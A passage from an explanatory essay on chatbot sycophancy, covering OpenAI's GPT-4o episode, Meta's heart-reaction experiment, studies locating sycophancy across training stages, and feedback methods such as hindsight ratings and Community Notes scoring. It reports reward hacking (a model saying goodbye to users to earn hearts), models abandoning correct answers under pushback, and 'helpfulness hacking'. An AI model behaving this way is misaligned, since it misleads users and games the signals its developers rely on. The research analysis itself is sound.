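Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was delighted with the longer one of 2 May and compared it to a good report on a service outage. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some AI experts were astonished that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, when Anthropic had developed one in 2022. That criticism seems fair, since OpenAI had already told the public that its models shouldn't be sycophantic. OpenAI said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but the longer explanation contains no promise to stop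 using thumbs ratings as a reward.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Researchers at Meta published a comparison in which only the weight on user feedback changed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Love reactions, which are hearts that people can attach to an answer from Meta's chatbot. Users give one to about 1 message in 1,000. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs ratings partly because hearts were more strongly linked to whether a new user was still active in the second week.

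Researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict the chance that a user would react with a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model using this reward and two others based on expert raters' judgments of helpfulness and safety. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from live users.

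| Result | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is clearly real, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%. The 9.7% gain is less certain, because its interval runs from 0.7% to 19% and the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Someone who gives one heart probably gives others, so the true interval is wider and may include zero. Even the larger gain amounts to 280 extra hearts per million answers, and the experiment didn't measure what people who gave no hearts thought of the change.

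The "bye" figures are a sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing what its designers wanted. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish, it answered with one farewell after another. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't.

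The farewells can explain only a small part of the gain. If saying "bye" doubles an answer's chance of a heart, adding it to another 2% of answers should raise the total number of hearts by about 2%. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% when hearts were given a weight of 0.1 in training and by 16% at a weight of 0.3. Those percentages don't mean much, because only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. If the scores are on the reward model's original scale, the difference of 0.25 between no hearts and a weight of 0.3 means that expert raters would prefer the answer trained without hearts about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% at a weight of 0.1. The paper's introduction says that helpfulness and safety were maintained,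 which is roughly fair at 0.1 but generous at 0.3.

The researchers didn't measure sycophancy, so it is unknown whether the more cheerful model also agreed with more false claims. But the reward model for heart reactions was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. Training needs another reward for truthfulness, which OpenAI believes its primary reward signal provided before April 2025.

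Han and colleagues also suggest using the reward model to check new models before release. Across ten earlier models, its average score predicted changes in the live rate of hearts with a correlation of 0.95. Such a check could stop a release that users would like less, but not one like HH, which users liked more. The researchers recommend combining it with separate checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety.

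### OpenAI's launch checks since the rollback

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would treat behavior problems, including deception and personality issues, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI released GPT-5 three months later and reported measurements of sycophancy in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages resembling real use, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on live conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with the main model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

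OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so a low score partly reflects that training, and the model could still flatter people in ways the score doesn't detect. The live results are better evidence because they come from real conversations. But OpenAI published only the relative drop, so the rate of sycophancy could have gone from 20% to 6% or from 2% to 0.6%.

OpenAI also kept using user feedback in training. GPT-5 includes a router, a program that selects which model answers each message. OpenAI continuously trains the router on several signals, including how often users prefer an answer, when they switch models, and measured correctness.

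Other problems with GPT-5 turned up after its launch. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model and published two new tests, one for unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot and one for conversations with signs of delusion or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, between the mid-August version and the new one, the share of acceptable answers rose from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance and from 27% to 93% on mental health. OpenAI built the tests from cases that its models were handling badly, so the low scores don't describe ordinary conversations. They still mean that GPT-5 had serious faults that OpenAI's launch tests weren't designed to measure, as GPT-4o had only months earlier.

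The company was also under pressure to make ChatGPT more appealing. That same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who spoke to The New York Times. Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

*GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on its August 2026 update to ChatGPT, covers emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm but has no section on sycophancy. In long conversations with simulated users, one of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave acceptable replies about self-harm 90.1% of the time, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released Sol anyway, noting that live tests had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate why the results differed.

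In both April 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI went ahead after live tests looked better than another check. The 2025 tests measured what users liked, while the 2026 tests checked for bad answers. Checking for bad answers is a much better use of an A/B test, though detecting a rare failure takes a very large test.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice (Willison, 2025). Users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and Fortune (2025) quotes one who had "literally lost my only friend overnight". Within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also admitted to reporters that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout".

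In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, for example as a friend, and 13% described depending on it for work, with some posts doing both. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. One wrote that "a lot of smart people are assholes", so a smarter model was no help if it was unpleasant.

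The posts came from only 381 accounts, which averaged nearly four posts each, so they can't show how many of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users felt this way. Lai also concludes that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. The evidence is that certain kinds of wording tended to appear in the same posts, which fits this explanation but can't establish cause.

The campaign lasted well beyond that week. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. People wrote about the relationship they had formed with GPT-4o, whether the newer models were adequate replacements, and whether OpenAI had treated users reasonably. Some complained that since September 2025 ChatGPT could switch to a different model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had picked GPT-4o.

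Users complained in April that GPT-4o was too flattering, and in August that OpenAI had removed it. These may have been different people, and neither group was a representative sample. Some who wanted GPT-4o back wanted a warmer tone rather than flattery, and others had built their work around its habits. But GPT-4o scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as its replacement, so people can become attached to a model whose behavior its maker considers a fault. In some experiments, users also preferred a sycophantic chatbot to a neutral one.

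The protests also show how strongly people feel, which votes and thumbs ratings don't. A thumbs-down from someone who is mildly annoyed counts the same as one from someone who has lost a tool they rely on every day. An A/B test could show that most people slightly prefer a new model but miss a small group for whom the change is a disaster. However, public protest gives the most weight to whoever posts most.

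OpenAI changed its products in response to the complaints. OpenAI (2026) credits feedback from GPT-4o's users with shaping the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and with new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Letting people choose a tone avoids imposing one group's taste on everybody, but it doesn't ensure that a friendlier ChatGPT will still correct them when they're wrong.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The #keep4o movement, in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to give plenty of notice. Some users started building their own versions, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI retired the model on the planned date, 641 days after its release.

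OpenAI justified the decision partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This is good evidence that few people used the model, but weaker evidence that few preferred it. OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, so most ChatGPT users could not choose it. Those who could had to select it from a menu, and some of their most personal conversations went to another model anyway. If the 0.1% was a share of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, about 800,000 people still chose GPT-4o each day.

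## Is user feedback the main cause of sycophancy?

Most explanations attribute sycophancy to preference training, which is any training on choices between answers, including RLHF. People like answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their choices learns to agree. The 2023 analysis of HH-RLHF by Sharma and colleagues and the theorems of Shapira and colleagues both show how this could happen. But if preference training were the only cause, a model that never had it wouldn't be sycophantic.

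*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early tests of that prediction, whose results conflicted. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already tended to agree with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of their tests on OpenAI's base models and found them at most very slightly sycophantic. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. The same year, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in the larger base versions of Google's PaLM, and more of it after instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning.

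Few developers release the versions between a base model and a finished chatbot, so researchers had little chance to see when sycophancy appeared. Several researchers have now observed this in small open models.

### Testing a model after every stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three model families for sycophancy: SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, and OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. It used three existing tests in which a higher score means more sycophancy.

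In the factual test, the model answers math and medical questions, then reads an argument for a wrong answer, which sometimes cites an invented paper. The score is how often the model abandons a correct answer. In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views on politics, philosophy or language research, then ask what the model thinks. The score is how often it sides with them, so 50% is neutral. The social test uses requests for advice and similar messages, and measures how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's assumptions.

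| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Factual | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Factual | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
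| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, but lowered it in four others, so the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. By contrast, the social scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning.

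OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This stage typically rewards answers that software can check, such as solutions to math problems. Yang and colleagues don't explain why this would make a model agree with people's politics.

The 92% figure understates the role of preference training in some cases. A model that doesn't favor users would still score 50% on the opinion test, because it would side with them half the time. Measured from 50%, Tülu 3 had 83% of its later sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning. Tülu 3 gained 19.9 points over its base model, and more than a third of that gain (7.2 points) came from preference training.

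Some changes were larger than the averages suggest. Part of the social test uses posts by people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. OLMo 3 validated the writer in 74% of its answers after supervised fine-tuning and in 88% after preference training. Human advisers did so 7% of the time and the base model 5%, though many of the base model's answers were incoherent. Supervised fine-tuning therefore accounts for most of the gap between OLMo 3 and people, but preference training widened it by 14 percentage points.

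Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for the source of sycophancy. They found a direction inside each finished model that corresponds to agreeing with a user's opinion, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Preference data scored higher than supervised fine-tuning data for OLMo 3, lower for Tülu 3 and the same for SmolLM3. But supervised fine-tuning showed the models 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training did, and it included the four highest-scoring datasets in every model family.

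This is weaker evidence than the test scores. The top datasets were full of words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly detect a cheerful tone. Preference training also learns from the difference between two answers, which counting examples doesn't measure. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones, and preference training can amplify even a small difference.

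### Influence and firmness

Yao and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had disagreed because they measured different things. They tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions and separated two situations. In one, the prompt contains a claim, such as "I think the answer is C", before the model answers. In the other, the model answers first and the user then objects.

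They also separated how much a claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. Both are measured in log-probabilities:

gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and answer C a probability of 20%. The gap between them is log(60/20), or 1.1. A finished chatbot gives the same two answers 97% and 1%, so its gap is log(97/1), or 4.6. A user then suggests C, which lowers both gaps by 2. The base model's gap becomes −0.9, so it switches to C. The chatbot's gap is still 2.6, so it keeps the correct answer. A researcher who counted only switches would conclude that training had removed the chatbot's sycophancy, even though the suggestion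 shifted both models equally.

Real models show a similar pattern. Post-training multiplied the typical gap between a model's top answer and its second choice by about 2 to 20, while accuracy on most of the question sets rose by only a few points. Firmer models are also less likely to switch away from wrong answers, so a low switching rate isn't necessarily good.

### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

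Every base model was already influenced by claims in the prompt, and by some sources more than others. For example, a professor's claim generally had more effect than one from a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each family and question set. They counted Tülu 3 and Meta's own Llama 3.1 chatbot separately, although both come from the same base model. In 196 of the 200 comparisons, the same source had more effect on both the base model and the finished one.

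"Deference" slightly overstates this, because merely mentioning an answer had a large effect. The sentence "One of the listed options is C" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. Attributing the answer to a professor or the user added only about 1 to the effect of a mention in base models, but 2 to 4 in the finished versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The tendency starts in the base model, but later training can make it several times stronger.

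The researchers tested how models responded when a user objected to their answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and no alternative. The three base models they could measure mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept the ones they held most firmly. Finished models, by contrast, gave up more than half of their least firmly held correct answers, and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones.

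The habit of giving in was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 family, the version at that stage gave in most often, and preference training reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every stage. For Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the researchers had only the base model and the finished chatbot, so they couldn't tell which stage was responsible.

Models switched answers more often when the user named an alternative. Trained models switched on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly when the user said "I think the answer is C" before they answered, and on 61% to 100% when the user said it in reply to their answer. OLMo 2 abandoned all of its highest-confidence answers, which doesn't look like weighing evidence. Qwen2.5's chatbot abandoned only about a quarter of its highest-confidence answers, so training doesn't have to produce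 this result.

These distinctions explain much of the earlier disagreement. Perez and colleagues put opinions in the prompt and found that base models agreed with those opinions. Researchers who disputed chatbots' answers found a tendency to back down that base models mostly lack. The factual test used by Yang and colleagues mixes the two situations, with half of its arguments before the question and half after the answer. It also always names an alternative answer, which may be why its base models scored so high for sycophancy.

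Firmness doesn't explain everything, though. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave base and finished models from five families seven kinds of misleading cue, including suggested answers and wrongly labeled examples. Four of the base models followed the cues only 0.2% to 4% as many times as their finished versions. (Qwen2.5's base model followed them more often than its chatbot did. Its developers had used earlier chatbots to filter and write some of its training text, which may be why.)

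Base models switched answers more often than chatbots with the prompts used by Yao and colleagues, as would be expected if base models hold their answers loosely. Gupta and colleagues compared total numbers of switches and found that the Llama 3.1 base model switched 11 times, while its chatbot switched about 5,950 times. They counted only questions that a model got right without the cue, so a less accurate model had fewer chances to switch, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. The two studies used different prompts and cues, and neither shows which difference matters.

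### Preference training without anyone's preferences

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, report the clearest case of preference training making a model more sycophantic. They tested OLMo 3 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers in 11 ways. It dropped 12% of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training.

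On Yang and colleagues' factual test, the same stage raised OLMo 3's score by only 3.3 points. The difference probably comes from the strength of the pressure. Blank and colleagues used mostly short objections, none of which named a wrong answer. But when a user named a wrong answer and cited a paper, OLMo 3 already gave in most of the time before preference training.

The developers of OLMo 3 used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Nobody compared the answers in about half of OLMo 3's pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write the preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, write the rejected answer, assuming the large model's would be better.

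Qwen3-32B is also 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to drop a correct answer when a user objects. Blank and colleagues suspected that OLMo 3 was learning this habit along with the better writing. When they trained it only on pairs that labeled Qwen3-32B's answer as preferred over Qwen3-0.6B's, it dropped 35% of its correct answers. When they swapped the labels, it dropped 0.6%.

Sycophancy wasn't visible in the data. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed a model wrongly giving in. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false assumption, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible for the sycophancy didn't reduce it. The student model apparently learned it from many small differences between the two writers, none of which looks like sycophancy.

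This result partly supports the usual explanation, because it shows that the preference stage can more than double one kind of sycophancy. But this can happen when the preferred answers are no more agreeable than the rejected ones, so a rise at that stage doesn't prove that anyone rewarded agreement.

### Who chose the preferred answers?

None of the three families that Yang and colleagues tested learned from the votes or thumbs ratings of ordinary users.

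| Model | How its developers chose the preferred answers |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | For most pairs, GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. |
| OLMo 3 | For about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B's answer always beat Qwen3-0.6B's. GPT-4.1 chose the winners and losers in most of the rest. |
| SmolLM3 | Its developers reused Tülu 3's pairs and added new ones in which Qwen3-32B's answer beat Qwen3-0.6B's. |

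The details for the other two models come from *Tulu 3* (2024) and Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025). Some of Tülu 3's prompts came from real chats, but the judgments did not.

Yang and colleagues argue that human preferences may be less responsible for sycophancy than developers' choices of training data. Their experiment can't support the part about human preferences, because its ratings came from GPT-4o instead of people. GPT-4o was instructed to reward truthfulness and had no personal stake in the answers. Arena voters often do have one, and they favored agreement even with invalid moral claims. Training on their votes could have a much larger effect on sycophancy than training on GPT-4o's ratings, or a smaller one, and we can't tell which from the results for these three model families.

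Human preferences also influence supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote much of the data for that stage. Hugging Face, for example, generated some of SmolLM3's fine-tuning data with Qwen3-32B. If a model learned to agree with users because they rewarded it, and another developer fine-tuned a second model on its answers, the second model would become sycophantic before its own preference training began. In a stage-by-stage test, that sycophancy would appear to come from supervised fine-tuning, even though it began with user feedback.

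As a first test, the researchers measured a set of human preference data with their direction for agreement. It scored lower than both the supervised fine-tuning data and the preference data of all three families. This is mild evidence against human preferences as the source of sycophancy, although ratings by other people may differ greatly from users' ratings of their own conversations.

### Supportive judges and user profiles

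Developers increasingly have a language model judge answers during training, and the judge's instructions can reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 20 values that sound harmless, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

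For each value, researchers trained two copies of a small Llama model, one with a judge that favored the value and one with a judge that favored its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposites. The gap was widest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

A copy trained with a neutral judge scored 37.9%, so a judge that favored the values raised the score by only about 2 points, and one that favored their opposites lowered it by 1. The researchers had also picked the 20 values from about 3,600 because they seemed likely to cause trouble. With 20 random values, the effects went in both directions. But the average gap had grown from only 1.7 points at step 500 and was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have widened it.

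A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without further training. Many companies now give their chatbots a short profile of the user or a memory of past conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement, each from an invented user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before each message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average.

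The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models weren't just reacting to the extra text. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Without a profile, a long personal conversation still raised the rate by about 2 points, even when it came from a different user, while a long conversation about math and science lowered it slightly.

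How users expressed themselves mattered more than the profile. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those who seemed open to it.

The 2.95 and 6.97 points are not directly comparable, so they don't show that profiles matter more than training. The training experiment used one small model and a short run, while the profile experiment used large commercial models and messages aimed at particular users. But the profile result means that a company could train a model well, test it without memory, and still release a chatbot that agrees too much with the users it has the most information about.

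### What this means for GPT-4o

The studies of open models are about why chatbots are sycophantic at all. The withdrawn GPT-4o update raises the narrower question of why it was more sycophantic than the previous version. A habit that both versions learned from the same early training can't explain that difference.

Supervised fine-tuning could explain the sycophancy if OpenAI changed that stage between the two versions. It may have, because the April update included fresher data and, in a passage Willison quotes, OpenAI says its updates start from a base model and go through supervised fine-tuning again. The changes to memory may also have contributed. The thumbs reward probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

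User feedback may not have a definite share in causing sycophancy, because the stages of training can multiply each other's effects. The earlier invented example of reweighting, in which agreement earns 0.2 more reward and β = 10, shows how this can happen.

| | No reward for agreement | Reward for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning leaves agreement at 1% | 1% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning raises agreement to 30% | 30% | 76% |

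Supervised fine-tuning alone adds 29 points and the reward from user feedback alone adds 6, but together they add 75. The other 40 points occur only when both are used. Removing the reward or replacing the fine-tuning data would prevent most of the problem, so someone who tried only one of these changes would conclude that they had found the main cause.

A direct test would be to train two copies of an open model after supervised fine-tuning, one on real users' ratings and the other on an AI judge's ratings of the same answers, and compare how often each agrees with false claims. Meta's experiment with hearts came close but didn't measure sycophancy.

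## How can feedback be collected and used so that it rewards accuracy?

Companies will keep using feedback even if other stages of training cause most sycophancy, because it covers requests that no test covers. Style control, comparisons with unchanged models and a penalty for endorsing false claims can correct some biases in the feedback afterward, but a vote doesn't record whether the answer was right. To find that out, a company can ask people later, ask different people or different questions, combine their ratings differently, or add checks that don't depend on whether people like the answer.

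### Asking after people know the outcome

Somebody who rates advice straight away is partly guessing how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that guess. A shop assistant who says that a television has 8K resolution may get a good rating at the counter whether it does or not. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, collected the ratings after the outcome instead. (The same two lead researchers wrote *Machine Bullshit*, which uses a similar shop.)

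Exposing real people to the results of bad advice would be slow and possibly unethical, so the researchers simulated the whole process. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who asked an assistant about three products and then bought one or none. The customer learned whether each purchase had the feature it needed before choosing the better of two such encounters. The researchers trained one assistant on 10,000 of these choices and another on choices made before the customer knew the outcome.

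They also scored each decision's value to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the needed feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scores 0.8. With immediate ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while the value of their purchases fell below zero, whereas both rose with hindsight ratings.

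The researchers then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. People rated the assistant from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
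| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A/B tests that use only immediate ratings can mislead. With about 100 people per assistant, the 0.05 difference in immediate ratings has a margin of error of nearly 0.3, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have concluded that the assistants did equally well.

However, a language model supplied all the ratings used in training, and people tested only the finished assistants. The simulator also had a table of the products' true features, whereas it would have to guess the outcome if someone asked whether to leave their job. Liang and colleagues argue that wrong guesses do less harm than misled raters, because the simulator doesn't see what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. That seems right, but a simulator that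 shared the assistant's factual errors would still reward advice based on them.

The method did little to reduce sycophancy in general. On TrustLLM, an existing set of tests, the original model scored 0.685 for sycophancy, where lower is better. The score rose to 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and fell to 0.667 after training with hindsight.

Instead of using a simulation, a company could ask its users about an answer a week later, but many wouldn't reply. Others, like the Claude users who went on believing something false, would never have learned whether the answer was right. Waiting also doesn't help if the company measures something unrelated to accuracy. OpenAI's HH update did well on next-day visits, but those visits don't show whether the previous day's answer was true.

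### Choosing the raters and the questions

Experts can catch errors that other people miss, but they are scarce and expensive. Arena is open to the public instead, and says in its FAQ that the best evaluations reflect "lived experience, not just expert opinion". Arena describes its expert ranking, Arena Expert, as a comparison of "general" and "expert" prompts, so the ranking is based on the type of question, not the voter's qualifications. People who ask expert questions probably know more than the average visitor, but they may well be asking because they don't know the answer.

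A representative panel can tell a company what the public prefers, rather than what visitors to a chatbot site prefer, but it will share the public's misconceptions. The Community Alignment results are encouraging, but if its raters were impartial mainly because they had no stake in the answers, a company could get much of the benefit by having someone other than the user judge each conversation. The company would have to pay that person and get the user's permission to share the conversation.

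Companies can also change what they ask voters. On DSArena, a site for comparing data-analysis reports, Sun and colleagues let voters tick reasons for their choice, including "More accurate", "Better charts" and "Faster". They then calculated a separate ranking from the votes with each reason, and different models led in different rankings. This is an easy way to learn more from a vote, but the site attaches the reasons only to the winning report, so a voter who preferred the report with better charts can't record that the other one was more accurate. Asking "Which do you prefer?" and "Which is more accurate?" separately would let voters record both judgments.

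It wouldn't give voters knowledge they lack, though. The paid raters who missed errors in assertive answers had been told to look for them.

Narrower questions may help more. *BrowserArena*, a site where people compare AI agents that browse the web, collects feedback on individual steps and on the overall result. The step-by-step judgments revealed three recurring problems: solving captchas, removing pop-up banners and going directly to web addresses. Checking whether an agent closed a pop-up is much easier than judging an hour of its work, but someone has to review every step.

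Replacing people with AI judges would save that time but would introduce new biases. Arena reported in September 2026 that language models used as judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

Another option is to keep the raters but change how their ratings are combined. X, formerly Twitter, does this in Community Notes, a program where volunteers write notes adding context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0, according to *Community Notes by X*, an online explanation of the algorithm. X shows a note publicly only if people who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022), the original paper on the method, uses the program's earlier name.

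The software predicts each rating with this formula:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this particular rater is. The number f_u represents the rater's viewpoint, and f_n the viewpoint the note appeals to. If the two have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up. The note's helpfulness score is i_n, its appeal after allowing for viewpoint. The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without labels for which side each rater is on, and attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint.

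Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1, 20 have a viewpoint of +1, and μ is 0.5. The raters are all equally generous, so i_u is 0 for each of them.

| Note | Average rating from the 80 | Average rating from the 20 | Plain average | f_n | Helpfulness score, i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.2 |

Note A wins on the plain average because the larger group loves it. The formula attributes all of that to viewpoint and gives note B the higher score. In this simple case, the score is the midpoint between the two groups' averages, minus 0.5, so the size of each group doesn't matter. (X's software also shrinks the estimates towards zero, which the example leaves out.)

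An attacker could exploit the same feature. If 14 accounts built a history of rating like the smaller group and then all rated note A helpful, that group's average would rise from 0 to 0.41. Note A's score would rise to 0.206, just above note B's. The attack would fail if the 14 accounts were in the larger group instead.

Researchers have found similar weaknesses in the actual Community Notes algorithm. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested it on simulated ratings and found that it suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful notes. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that, after adjusting for viewpoint, the formula gives every rater equal influence on a note's score, which slows agreement and leaves the score exposed to careless and strategic raters. They propose estimating how closely each rater's verdicts match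 the quality of the notes, which resembles the suggestion that Arena identify careless voters rather than individual careless votes.

For chatbots, this kind of scoring could counter one form of sycophancy. An answer that tells a left-wing user that the left is always correct would please that user but annoy others, so it would get a low score. But many people would have to rate the same answer, whereas an Arena battle normally gets one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt. The method also can't remove a preference that both sides share. Nearly everyone on Arena likes longer answers, so a padded answer could still score very well. An answer that repeats a popular myth could too.

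### Training a model on cross-party approval

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose letting language models write notes while humans continue to rate them. Three of the team work on Community Notes at X. The team also suggests training the models on the ratings, which it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a new note, and the software would calculate the note's helpfulness score from those predictions and use it as the reward.

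Predicted ratings would make up for the shortage of real ones, because the reward model could predict how each group would rate every draft. However, the proposal is a research agenda and includes no results on whether such a reward makes notes more accurate.

The most serious risk that Li and colleagues name is "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that persuade all sides without being true. Approval across viewpoints is harder to win than ordinary approval, but false notes could still win it. Under strong optimization pressure, a few false notes that everyone finds convincing could outweigh many accurate ones. They suggest having one AI attack a note and another defend it, so that the human rater can judge their arguments instead of assessing the note unaided. This remedy is also only a proposal, and a rater who can't check the facts might favor the AI that argues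 better, even if it is wrong.

They also expect a model to settle on a bland style that offends nobody. Rewarding unusual approaches as well as high scores might prevent this, though a developer would then have to decide how much approval to give up for variety. The other two risks are that volunteers will stop writing notes if machines do it faster, and that raters won't keep up with the number of new notes. Reusing approved notes on similar posts would save some work, but a note attached to the wrong post could damage trust in the system.

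### Fact-checks beside the votes

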